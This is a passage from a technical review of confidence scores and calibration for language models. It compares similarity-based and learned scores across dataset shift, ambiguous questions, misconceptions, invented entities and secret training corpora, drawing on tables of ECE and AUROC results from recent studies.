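Measuring agreement with 100 further answers involves no fitting, so it avoids errors from applying a fit to shifted data. This method's ECE on factual questions was still 0.141, not much lower than BASC's. This suggests that most of BASC's remaining error on those questions came from the difference between agreement and correctness, which better transfer would not fix. The comparison under shift doesn't include a score trained on graded answers, so it doesn't show whether scores trained on agreement transfer better than scores trained on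 grades.

### Preserving early uncertainty during fine-tuning

Some methods aim to prevent overconfidence while a model is learning a task. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues observed that calibration error was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the model from that early stage and starts training again with two extra penalties:

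$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha L_{\text{EPR}} + \beta L_{\text{PSR}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for wrong labels. The second penalises predictions that differ from those of the early copy. For the third, the method averages the early copy's hidden states for each label into a "prototype", then turns each training example's similarity to the prototypes into probabilities that the model should stay close to. EUA-Cal therefore uses closeness during training but computes no distance when the finished model answers a question.

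The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on other multiple-choice sets. The last column shows the ECE when they fine-tuned the model on the same dataset as the test:

| Test set | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Easy | ECE, EUA-Cal on ARC-Easy | ECE, EUA-Cal on the test's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.065 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
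| SciQ (science) | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 0.183 | 0.093 | 0.036 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.254 | 0.125 | Not reported |

EUA-Cal roughly halved the error on the two more difficult shifts and almost matched its original performance on SciQ. But its ECE on ARC-Challenge was more than twice as high as when it was trained on questions from that dataset, so the harder questions don't explain the whole increase. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge also fell from 79.8% to 77.6%. An ECE of 0.125 on everyday knowledge is still too high for a user who wants to choose a confidence threshold based only on the stakes.

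### New subjects, languages and model versions

How well probes work on other datasets varies with the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Llama's probes predicted correctness better than always guessing the more common outcome, by 18.9 percentage points on the probe's own dataset and 15.2 on other datasets. On other datasets, Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse than this baseline on average. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that its signals transferred between similar datasets, but not consistently among factual recall, logic and mathematics.

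*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's forecasts of news events would be right. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044 on the original test set, 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. All three sets count as news forecasting, so a developer could easily have missed the difference.

Similar accuracy may be a better predictor of calibration transfer than closeness in meaning. *Shared Doubt* (2026) applied probes trained in one language to another, and calibration transferred best when the model's accuracy was similar in both. *BaseCal* (2026) also attributes the failure of temperature scaling on new datasets to changes in accuracy. A score can rank answers equally well in two languages and still be too high in the one where the model makes more mistakes.

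Developers may update a model after fitting a confidence score to it. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) took a score fitted on one version of a model and applied it to versions from other stages of training. The AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893 and the ECE between 0.092 and 0.119. Transfer to models trained by another method was less consistent in the later stages, so developers should recheck a score after a major update.

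### Would broader training data solve the problem?

One objection to Yax and colleagues is that they trained each score on a single dataset. Training on graded answers from many subjects would leave fewer questions far from the training data, and the score might also learn signs of error common to many subjects.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, provide the most useful evidence on this. They trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence on a mixture of academic questions, mathematics and trivia. On new questions from these three sources, its ECE was between 0.04 and 0.08. They then tested it on common misconceptions, medicine and law. A second version also learned to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Each cell gives the ECE followed by the AUROC:

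| Test set | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.10, 0.67 | 0.18, 0.73 | 0.13, 0.76 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.18, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.79 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.33, 0.58 | 0.20, 0.63 | 0.15, 0.66 |

Training on several subjects improved the ranking of answers on every new test set, and training on both tasks improved it further. Training on the comparison task alone also transferred more consistently with three subjects than with one. These results support the reply. But even the best version had an ECE of 0.13 to 0.15 on new subjects, well above its ECE on familiar ones, and its calibration on misconceptions was worse than before training.

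The way Steyvers and colleagues made the training targets may help explain that last result. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how often the answers agreed, and used graded answers to convert each level of agreement into an accuracy. Without this conversion, ECE on the original subjects was much higher, at 0.23 to 0.40. But the conversion is an average over those subjects, and a given level of agreement may well correspond to lower accuracy on common misconceptions.

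The kind of variety in the training data may matter more than the number of datasets. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes each combination of model and task by its average confidence and accuracy as the prompt gains examples, and uses this description to check whether the training data cover a new task. By this measure, coverage depends on whether the training data include similar patterns of confidence and accuracy rather than similar subjects, so a task on a new subject can be well covered if the model is overconfident in a familiar way.

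Training on broader data would probably fix calibration more easily than it would help detect consistent errors. In the earlier example, where the model gave a wrong option 95% probability on half of the questions, training on graded answers from the new subject would lower the score from 0.82 to about 0.48. The score would then be calibrated, but it would still be the same for every question. Separating right answers from wrong ones would require another signal that differs between them, and more labels can't add one if the model's hidden states don't contain it. A direct test would keep the number of graded answers fixed, vary the number of subjects and report results separately for questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

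## Kinds of error that each score misses

How well a confidence score detects an error depends on what caused it, and similarity signals and learned scores are weak at detecting different kinds of error.

### Ambiguous questions

"When did the war end?" is an ambiguous question on a familiar topic. A similarity signal would give high confidence because the training text contains many similar questions, and the signal measures only closeness to that text, not whether the user named the war. A learned score could be low, but only if one of its inputs differs between clear and ambiguous questions.

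Scores based on answer probability or consistency often miss errors caused by ambiguous questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question was clear and had one right answer, another had several acceptable answers, and the third lacked a key detail, so only a request for clarification counted as right. The models almost never asked for clarification. They usually picked one reading and kept to it, which made their answers look probable and consistent. Mixing ambiguous questions with clear ones lowered the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of answer probability from 0.580 to 0.438.

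Questions with several right answers caused the opposite problem. If a model knows five desert animals and is equally likely to name any of them, each has a probability of only 0.2, and repeated answers differ even though all are right. On these questions, the PRR of answer probability was 0.417, and that of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. A score fitted to answer probability alone can't fix both problems, because a low probability doesn't signal an error on these questions, while a high one is misleading on the other kind. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every model and dataset it tested. However, its method needs training questions labelled as ambiguous or clear.

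### Misconceptions and outdated facts

Many texts repeat the false claim that only the tip of the tongue tastes sweetness, so a model asked which part of the tongue tastes sweetness may repeat it too. A closeness score would miss this error whether it was measured from the question or the answer, because both are similar to text in the training data.

A learned score has a better chance of catching this error because graders would mark the answer wrong. But the score still needs a signal that separates this answer from a true one that the model gives just as consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared errors that a model repeats with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Existing methods had AUROCs of up to about 0.90 on the varying errors, but all did much worse on the repeated ones, where the previously best untrained method did no better than random guessing. Trained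 probes generally did better than untrained methods on repeated errors, but their performance also fell, especially on a different set of questions. This agrees with what Yax and colleagues found about confidence on unfamiliar topics.

Labels can still help on familiar kinds of question. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) classed 48% of errors on TriviaQA as wrong knowledge, in which the model had settled on a false association. On the same test, three detectors based on hidden states had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for three methods based on output uncertainty. These figures cover all errors, so the detectors may have done worse on the wrong-knowledge ones.

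Both scores can miss errors caused by facts that have changed since training. If someone breaks the marathon record after a model's training ends, the model will probably give the old record. A similarity signal would be high because the old record appears in many training texts. A learned score would also be high if developers graded the examples used to fit it while the old record stood. Suppose the model was right on 95% of questions about sports records at that time, and athletes have since broken a tenth of those records. Accuracy would drop to about 86% while the learned score stayed at 0.95. Refitting the score would correct the average, but it would lower confidence equally for broken and unbroken records unless the score also used an input that distinguished them, such as web search results.

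### Reasoning slips and frequent associations

A model is asked for the original price of a coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount. If it adds 20% to £80, it will answer £96 instead of £100. The training text contains many near-identical problems, so a score based on the question's distance from that text will miss this error.

Signals from the answer are more useful, because a model that makes a mistake once may not make the same one again. On grade-school mathematics, Tong and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.790 for SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with further samples, and 0.806 for the best detector based on hidden states. Semantic entropy, another sampling method, performed at chance (0.503). Vazhentsev and colleagues found that distance can also help on this kind of problem if developers measure it on the answer's tokens and fit it to labels.

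Slips are harder to detect when a common association causes them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, from July 2026, gives the example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash. In another example, a model asked whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein did *not* formulate special relativity may choose Einstein, because so many texts connect him with relativity.

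The paper's theory treats an answer as the result of a competition between two paths. Each path combines a cue in the prompt with a relation that the model retrieves. One path leads to the right answer, and a more common one, the shortcut, leads to the wrong answer. Let f be how common a path is in the pretraining corpus and r how reliably it leads to its own answer. Then, approximately,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{f_{\text{shortcut}}}{f_{\text{right}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{shortcut}}}{r_{\text{right}}}$$

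If the shortcut is nine times as common and both paths are equally reliable, the wrong answer is about nine times as probable as the right one.

This result depends on the strong assumption that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two paths. In practice the word "not" should favour the right path. If it does so by a factor of 3, the wrong answer is still three times as probable as the right one, but a factor of 20 would make the right answer more probable. The paper presents the assumption as a simplification and allows for such evidence in a more general version.

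If the theory is right, density can be misleading, because more text about Einstein and relativity would raise the density around the question and also make the wrong answer more likely.

To test whether models make such errors despite knowing the facts, the researchers wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists and one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts in two separate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort answered both correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors.

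Every model erred less often when the incorrect scientist was more famous than the correct one, judging by Wikipedia page views, article length and links. Counting how often each name occurs would therefore be a poor way to predict these errors. The researchers suggest that specific associations, such as that between a person and an award, lead models to the wrong name, but they could not measure how often these associations occurred in the training data.

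Tong and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested the effect of frequency directly. They further trained three open models on facts about invented people, varying how often a fact appeared with one person rather than another. All three models shifted towards the person paired more often with the fact, although the size of the shift differed about tenfold between Ministral 3 and Llama 3.2. The experiment measured changes in log-probability rather than error rates, so it supports the proposed cause but does not show how many real errors that cause explains.

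Strong associations also support right answers. In the scientist questions, removing a single keyword changed the model's preference by 0.50 on average when its answer was right and by 0.45 when it was wrong. A score based on the strength of an association would therefore not separate right answers from wrong ones. Standard detectors also did poorly on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to these questions. AUROCs were 0.57 to 0.66 for detectors based on hidden states and 0.53 to 0.58 for those based on output uncertainty.

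Tong and colleagues' own detector did better by testing what happens after a keyword is removed:

1. It finds the keyword that most affects the model's preference between two candidate answers.
2. It removes that keyword and measures the effect of each remaining one.
3. A classifier trained on right and wrong answers uses these effects to predict whether the original answer was right.

If a misleading keyword caused an error, removing it often leads the model to the right answer. If the original answer was right, removing its main support more often leaves the model without a clear answer. The detector had an AUROC of 0.794 on all the scientist questions and 0.910 on those where the model had learned the relevant facts. Without retraining, it reached 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. This is encouraging evidence that a learned score can work on new subjects, but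 the new questions had the same two-candidate format. The full method also requires running the model many times per question.

### Invented entities and contradicted documents

A similarity signal might not reveal that a user is asking about a drug that doesn't exist, such as the side effects of "Velmorine". The name should appear nowhere in the training data, but phrase counts of zero are also common for ordinary wording, so a count of zero doesn't single out the invented name. An embedding may also place the question close to thousands of questions about real drugs.

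A model can also contradict a document that the user supplies. Suppose a contract sets a notice period of 47 days and the model gives it as 30, a much more common figure. The wrong answer would look more typical of the training data than the right one. A learned score could catch this error, but only if its graders had checked answers against the supplied documents, not just for general factual accuracy.

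Agnimo and colleagues included both kinds of error in their benchmark of 46 uncertainty scores. They used Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, and up to 2,000 test questions for each of four tasks. In the first, people had marked statements in the models' answers that a supplied document contradicted or did not support. The second and third tested short and long factual answers, and the fourth asked about entities that don't exist. A language model judged the answers in the last three tasks. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors, averaged over the three models:

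| Score | Supplied documents | Short facts | Long answers | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy (sampling) | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
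| Semantic density (sampling) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Claim-conditioned probability checks whether the model's likely alternative words would change the meaning of its answer. It was the most dependable score in the table, but counting the tokens in an answer worked better on tasks with supplied documents.

The rankings changed greatly between tasks. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks for the same model. Between models on the same task, it was 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short facts, but only 0.34 for supplied documents and 0.30 for invented entities. A developer who chose a score by its results on short facts could easily pick one that fails on invented entities, as semantic density did.

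The distance scores were often worse than chance, meaning that they tended to place wrong answers closer to the reference set than correct ones. On supplied documents, reversing the Mahalanobis distance would have given an AUROC of 0.73, higher than any of the 46 scores achieved. Answer length may explain part of this. Longer answers contained more errors, and averaging hidden states over all the tokens in an answer tends to bring long answers closer to the centre of the reference set.

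The choice of reference set may also matter. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distances to training examples from each task without selecting good answers. On invented entities, the models accepted the false premise in 83% to 96% of test cases. If the training examples were similar, the typical answer was wrong and a correct refusal was unusual. The original distance had an AUROC of 0.26 for Mistral and 0.18 for the smaller Llama, but about 0.6 for the larger Llama, so reversing it would have improved the score for the first two models and worsened it for the third. A developer would need labelled answers for each model to learn which direction to use.

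These results are strong evidence against using an unadjusted distance to detect such errors, at least for small, older models. They do not test learned calibration, because none of the 46 scores was fitted using answers labeled right or wrong.

### Correct answers to unfamiliar questions

Similarity signals can also cause false alarms. The question "If a zorf has seven legs and three zorfs are in a boat, how many zorf legs are in the boat?" contains an unknown word, like the question about Velmorine, but it includes everything the model needs to answer 21. A distance that reacts to the unknown word would lower confidence for both questions. A learned score could distinguish them if its graded examples included both invented facts and self-contained puzzles. SDM rejected almost all of Schmaltz's shuffled film reviews, which supports the concern about false alarms.

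The table below summarises how each approach would handle these cases. Cells marked E are based mainly on experiments, and those marked A mainly on argument.

| Case | Confidence from similarity | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question, familiar topic | Too high (A) | Less accurate without information about ambiguity (E) |
| Common misconception | Too high (A) | Weak on repeated errors, especially on new questions (E) |
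| Fact changed since training | Too high (A) | Too high until refitted (A) |
| Reasoning slip, familiar material | Too high if based on the question (A) | Fairly good on mathematics, often poor when a common association misleads the model (E) |
| False premise or invented entity | Unreliable, with a direction that varies by model (E) | Useful if the graded examples include such questions (A) |
| Answer contradicts a document | Worse than chance (E) | Useful if graders checked answers against documents (A) |
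| Correct answer, unfamiliar question | Too low (A) | Depends on similar graded examples (A) |

### Rewording and changes of meaning

A confidence score should stay about the same when only the wording changes, and it should usually change when the answer means something different. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested 10 scores on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They measured three properties:

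- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the score when the instructions change but the answer keeps its meaning.
- Stability is the same calculation for differently worded answers with the same meaning, under a fixed prompt.
- Sensitivity is how much more the score differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones.

For example, if a model answers "Paris" several times with a score of 0.8 and "Lyon" once with a score of 0.5, the sensitivity for that question is 0.3. If both answers score 0.8, the sensitivity is zero.

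On a set of science questions, robustness ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 and stability from 0.92 to 1.00, but sensitivity was at most 0.21. A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers, had the lowest sensitivity, 0.00, but an expected calibration error of only 0.06. The probe with the highest sensitivity reads the end of the answer and had a calibration error of 0.15.

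A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows how a score can perform well while ignoring the answer. They gave each question a difficulty drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and used the resulting chance of success as the score for every answer to it. This score was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83, but it couldn't help a user choose between two answers to the same question. Any similarity signal based only on the question has the same limitation, although the study did not test distance scores.

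Low sensitivity isn't always a fault, because two different answers may both be wrong and should then get the same low score. The measure also depends on the range of the scores. Platt scaling reduced the sensitivity of answer probability from 0.17 to 0.04 without changing its AUROC, which suggests that it mostly narrowed the range. Because the measure ignores correctness, a rise in score for the wrong answer counts as much as a fall.

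The robustness results are also limited because the researchers reworded only the instructions, not the questions. Rewording a question can change the answer itself. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is put in equivalent words from those that persist in any wording. Asking a question in several ways could reveal the first kind, but persistent errors would still look consistent.

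### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Hybrid uncertainty quantification matches the two families of scores with two kinds of uncertainty. It uses distance to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and the model's probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or data. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) also links epistemic uncertainty to prompts outside the training distribution or in areas where the model has had little exposure, but it calls the two-way split too crude for language models.

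Distance from the training data only approximately reflects what a model knows. A model may know how to solve a puzzle unlike those in its training data, in which case a confidence score based on distance will be too low. The score will be too high if the model has a false belief about a subject that the data covers extensively.

A learned probability of correctness does not distinguish errors caused by an ambiguous question from errors caused by missing knowledge. Suppose a user who asks "When did the war end?" is equally likely to mean either of two wars, and the model has a 90% chance of knowing each date. If the model answers for one war without asking which, it has a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) of giving the date the user wants. A clear question about an obscure treaty might also have a 45% chance of a correct answer. A perfectly calibrated score would be the same for both questions, although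 the model should ask for clarification in the first case and search for the answer in the second.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate uncertainty due to a model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty inherent in the text. It used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. A small model may be unsure of the next word after both "The capital of Mongolia is" and "My favourite colour is". A larger model would probably be confident only about the first, which suggests that the small model lacks knowledge there, while the second is unpredictable for any model. The researchers found that simple probes on the small model's internal vectors could predict where the larger model would be more confident, and that probes trained on one type of text worked on others.

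This is evidence that models represent the two kinds of uncertainty differently. But Ahdritz and colleagues predicted confidence about single tokens, not whether whole answers were right. A larger model can also make the same errors as a smaller one, and its confidence is then a poor measure of what is true.

Another approach compares several clarified versions of a question. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which concerns medical questions, describes methods that generate such versions and measure how much the model's outputs vary. Entropy gives one way to split the uncertainty. If p_m is the distribution of answers to clarified version m, then

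$$H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement between versions}$$

Suppose a user asks when "the war" ended and is equally likely to mean either of two wars. If the model gives 1918 a probability of 1 for one war and 1945 a probability of 1 for the other, the total entropy is 1 bit. All of it comes from disagreement between the two versions of the question, so asking the user which war they mean would help. If the model gives each date a probability of one half for both versions, the total is still 1 bit but the disagreement is zero, so clarification won't help. The entropy that remains after clarification isn't purely epistemic, because a clear question can have several right answers.

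*Why Don't You Know?* treats missing knowledge, ambiguous input and multiple valid answers as three separate sources of uncertainty. It notes that a user can remove ambiguity by clarifying the question, so ambiguity doesn't fit the usual definition of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. These sources are also hard to separate in tests. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to measure only epistemic uncertainty and treats any ambiguity in its datasets as negligible, but acknowledges that some may remain. A score that does well in such a test may therefore do so partly because it detects unclear questions.

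## Estimating closeness when the training data are secret

Most users of a language model can't measure how close a question is to the model's pretraining corpus, because the developers of the leading models keep their corpora secret. The studies that counted documents or phrases mostly used smaller models with public corpora. For other models, users must use substitutes that measure something slightly different.

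### What developers disclose

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on how much they reveal about their main models. Five of the 100 criteria concern properties of the training data: their size, languages and subject areas, whether any outside party can access them, and whether the company describes them well enough for others to reproduce them. On average, companies met 15% of these five criteria. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, met none. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests used to evaluate its model. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, but IBM met all five criteria, so companies still seem to have some choice.

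Models that anyone can download are not much better in this respect. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, but they met only the criterion on data size. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists 16 notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue that large developers are avoiding a legal duty to disclose. Even with a full list of sources, an outsider would have to collect all the text again before counting anything.

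### What an open corpus makes possible

The computation is practical. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. The system sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For the open OLMo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer, using one machine with 64 virtual CPUs and 40 terabytes of disk space.

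Building such an index takes more work. For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used for OLMo 3. This took seven days on 16 computers with 380 processor cores each, and the project needed about 100 terabytes of storage. That is a lot for a university but little for a company that trains leading models, so a developer could compute these counts even if nobody else can.

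An exact match is still limited evidence. The OLMoTrace researchers warn that a matching document may not have caused the answer and does not show that the answer is true. Exact matching also misses close copies. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables, each new name broke the match. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source highly.

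### Task sets and popularity counts

Users of a closed model can instead measure how close each new question is to graded questions from their own task, as Mbacke and colleagues do and as Schmaltz does in SDM. This method assumes that the model is about as accurate on new questions as on similar graded ones, and it does not show what the model learned in pretraining.

Researchers can also estimate the hidden corpus from public text. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3 by scaling up document counts from OpenWebText, a much smaller open collection, to the size of GPT-3's training data. The method assumes that the two collections have a similar mix of subjects, and it works worst for rare facts, because a count of zero in the small collection is still zero after scaling.

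Web search covers far more text. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) used Google as a stand-in for the training data of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini, searching for pages that contained both a concept's name and its identifier in a formal catalogue. Searching for the pair is better than searching for the name alone because a page with both probably states that the identifier belongs to that concept.

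However, the number of results that a search engine reports can be badly wrong. In *A difference of a factor of 70,000*, Davis (2015) searched Google for an exact phrase, and Google reported about 2,840,000 results but returned only 40. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search*, Google describes the counts as "really broad estimates" that don't necessarily measure popularity. Even an accurate count would include pages that the developer filtered out of the training data and miss books and other material that is not on the open web.

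Mozafari and colleagues were able to check two other substitutes against true counts. They took people, places, organisations, artworks and products, and for each type kept the 200 that occurred most often in OLMo 3's corpus and the 200 that occurred least often. They then compared the counts with Wikipedia page views and with the model's own judgments of popularity. The table gives rank correlations with the true counts, using the 32-billion-parameter model:

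| Substitute | All entities | Rare entities | Frequent entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Model rates popularity from 0 to 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Model chooses the more popular of two | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The high correlations in the first column depend on the choice of entities. Because the researchers left out entities of middling frequency, a measure that ranked every frequent entity above every rare one, but ordered each group at random, would have a correlation of about 0.75. The results therefore show that page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they give almost no evidence of whether page views can rank the obscure entities by how often they appear in the training data. That is a serious weakness for a confidence score, since models make many of their errors on rare facts.

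Asking the model to compare two names worked somewhat better and needs no access to its internals. But the researchers estimated that their full set of comparisons took about 4.8 million prompts. A user could compare each new name with a short fixed list instead, which would give a coarser ranking.

### Signs that a model recognises a name

People who have a model's weights can look for signs of familiarity in its hidden states. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities without giving them any documents. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

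Some features were active almost exclusively for known entities and others for unknown ones. One unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan". When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter model, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening it could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist.

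In that study, "known" meant that the model could answer, so the features need not reflect how often a name appears in the corpus. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested the link between features and name frequency with the Pythia models, whose corpus is public. They replaced real names with invented ones and searched the corpus for a sample of each. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name at most twice. Simple probes distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters.

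Probes like these might only detect that a name looks invented. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, addressed this objection by also testing real but obscure entities, such as lower-league athletes and small villages. In four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, measures of the concentration of internal activity separated famous names from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. Both studies compared extremes, so they don't show how well such signals rank moderately famous names.

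Brzezinka's results also show that a model can recognise a name without answering correctly about it. Familiarity could be read almost perfectly at every model size, but the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest for only 19. Fully correct meant that all five attempts passed a strict check. With a more lenient check, the counts were 6 and 33. A confidence score based on familiarity would have been high for all 42 athletes in every model.

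Separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes was much harder. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the largest model, but results were inconsistent across models, and there were few athletes to test. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature for uncertainty that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. One explanation, from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), is that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it associates with the subject, so a strong but false association looks much like a correct memory.

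Even so, these signals can add information that is missing from the answer. Two thirds of the athletes in Brzezinka's test were obscure or invented, yet in 2,520 answers the models declined only twice and hedged once. Srinivas and colleagues found that Pythia preferred specific answers about unknown people, even when a vaguer answer, such as "a region in his country", would have been correct.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, went further and estimated the counts themselves. For a relation such as the instrument that a musician plays, they tried to predict the hidden state o for the answer from the hidden state s for the subject, using one linear formula for every musician:

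$$o \approx W s + b$$

The formula worked better for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together more often in the corpus, with a correlation of 0.82. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it worked reliably once the pairs in a relation appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The researchers then trained a regression to estimate how often a term occurs from how well the formula works. The regression gave useful approximate counts for a second model with a different corpus. This method is one of the few ways to estimate exposure when a model's weights are public but its training data are not. However, it covers only facts that fit a known relation, and it can't be used on models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, whose weights are secret.

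### A small test on sports leagues

In 2026, an engineering manager with no background in AI research posted an informal test of several substitutes that any user could try. It covered eight sports leagues, from the National Football League to Finnish women's basketball, and four models: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. Half of the 640 questions asked for a league's total playing time in the season ending in 2023. The models could search the web for these, and each model answered every question five times in each of two runs. The other half asked for the winning score in a league's final game, with web search turned off. These were meant to show whether the model had learned about the league in training.

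The engineer measured the accuracy of each answer as 1 minus its relative error, and the stability of each set of five as 1 minus the standard deviation divided by the mean. Average accuracy had almost no relationship with stated confidence (R² = 0.02, where 1 means the points fall exactly on a straight line) but a very strong one with stability (R² = 0.94). The R² for stability rose to 0.995 when the engineer dropped the cases in which a model had declined the closed-book question, which left 52 of the 64 points.

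Part of that correlation is built into the measures. Suppose four of the five answers are right and the fifth is too low by a fraction e. Average accuracy A and stability S are then

$$A = 1 - \frac{e}{5}, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{e/\sqrt{5}}{1 - e/5}$$

If the wrong answer is 30% too low, average accuracy is 94% and stability is about 86%. If it is 10% too low, accuracy is 98% and stability is about 95%. Both depend only on e, the size of this error, so leagues that differed only in e would fall almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² above 0.99. The majority answer would be right in each case, so low stability would make the user doubt a correct answer.

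The correlation would have been weaker if the models had often repeated the same mistake. Five answers that are all 10% too low have a stability of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. The five points furthest from the line all came from the two least-covered leagues, and in four of them the answers were likewise more consistent than accurate. In some, the model had not looked up the number of games and kept guessing too high. The useful finding is therefore that such errors were uncommon on these questions, rather than the R² itself. A better test would check whether the stability of one set of answers predicts the accuracy of a separate set.

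Dropping topics on which the model declines a closed-book question is sensible, but it assumes that the model will decline when it doesn't know the answer. Gemini 3 Flash always guessed, even about games played after its training data ended, so the filter removed none of its answers. Brzezinka's results on famous athletes also make it doubtful that a model that answers one question about a league knows the rest.

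The engineer also compared Gemini's accuracy with the number of Google results for each league. Accuracy was lowest for the three leagues with the fewest results. But the model could search the web for these questions, so it may have done worse because there was less to find online, regardless of what was in its training data. The engineer says the work is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and that the measures suit only numerical answers.

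### What developers could offer instead

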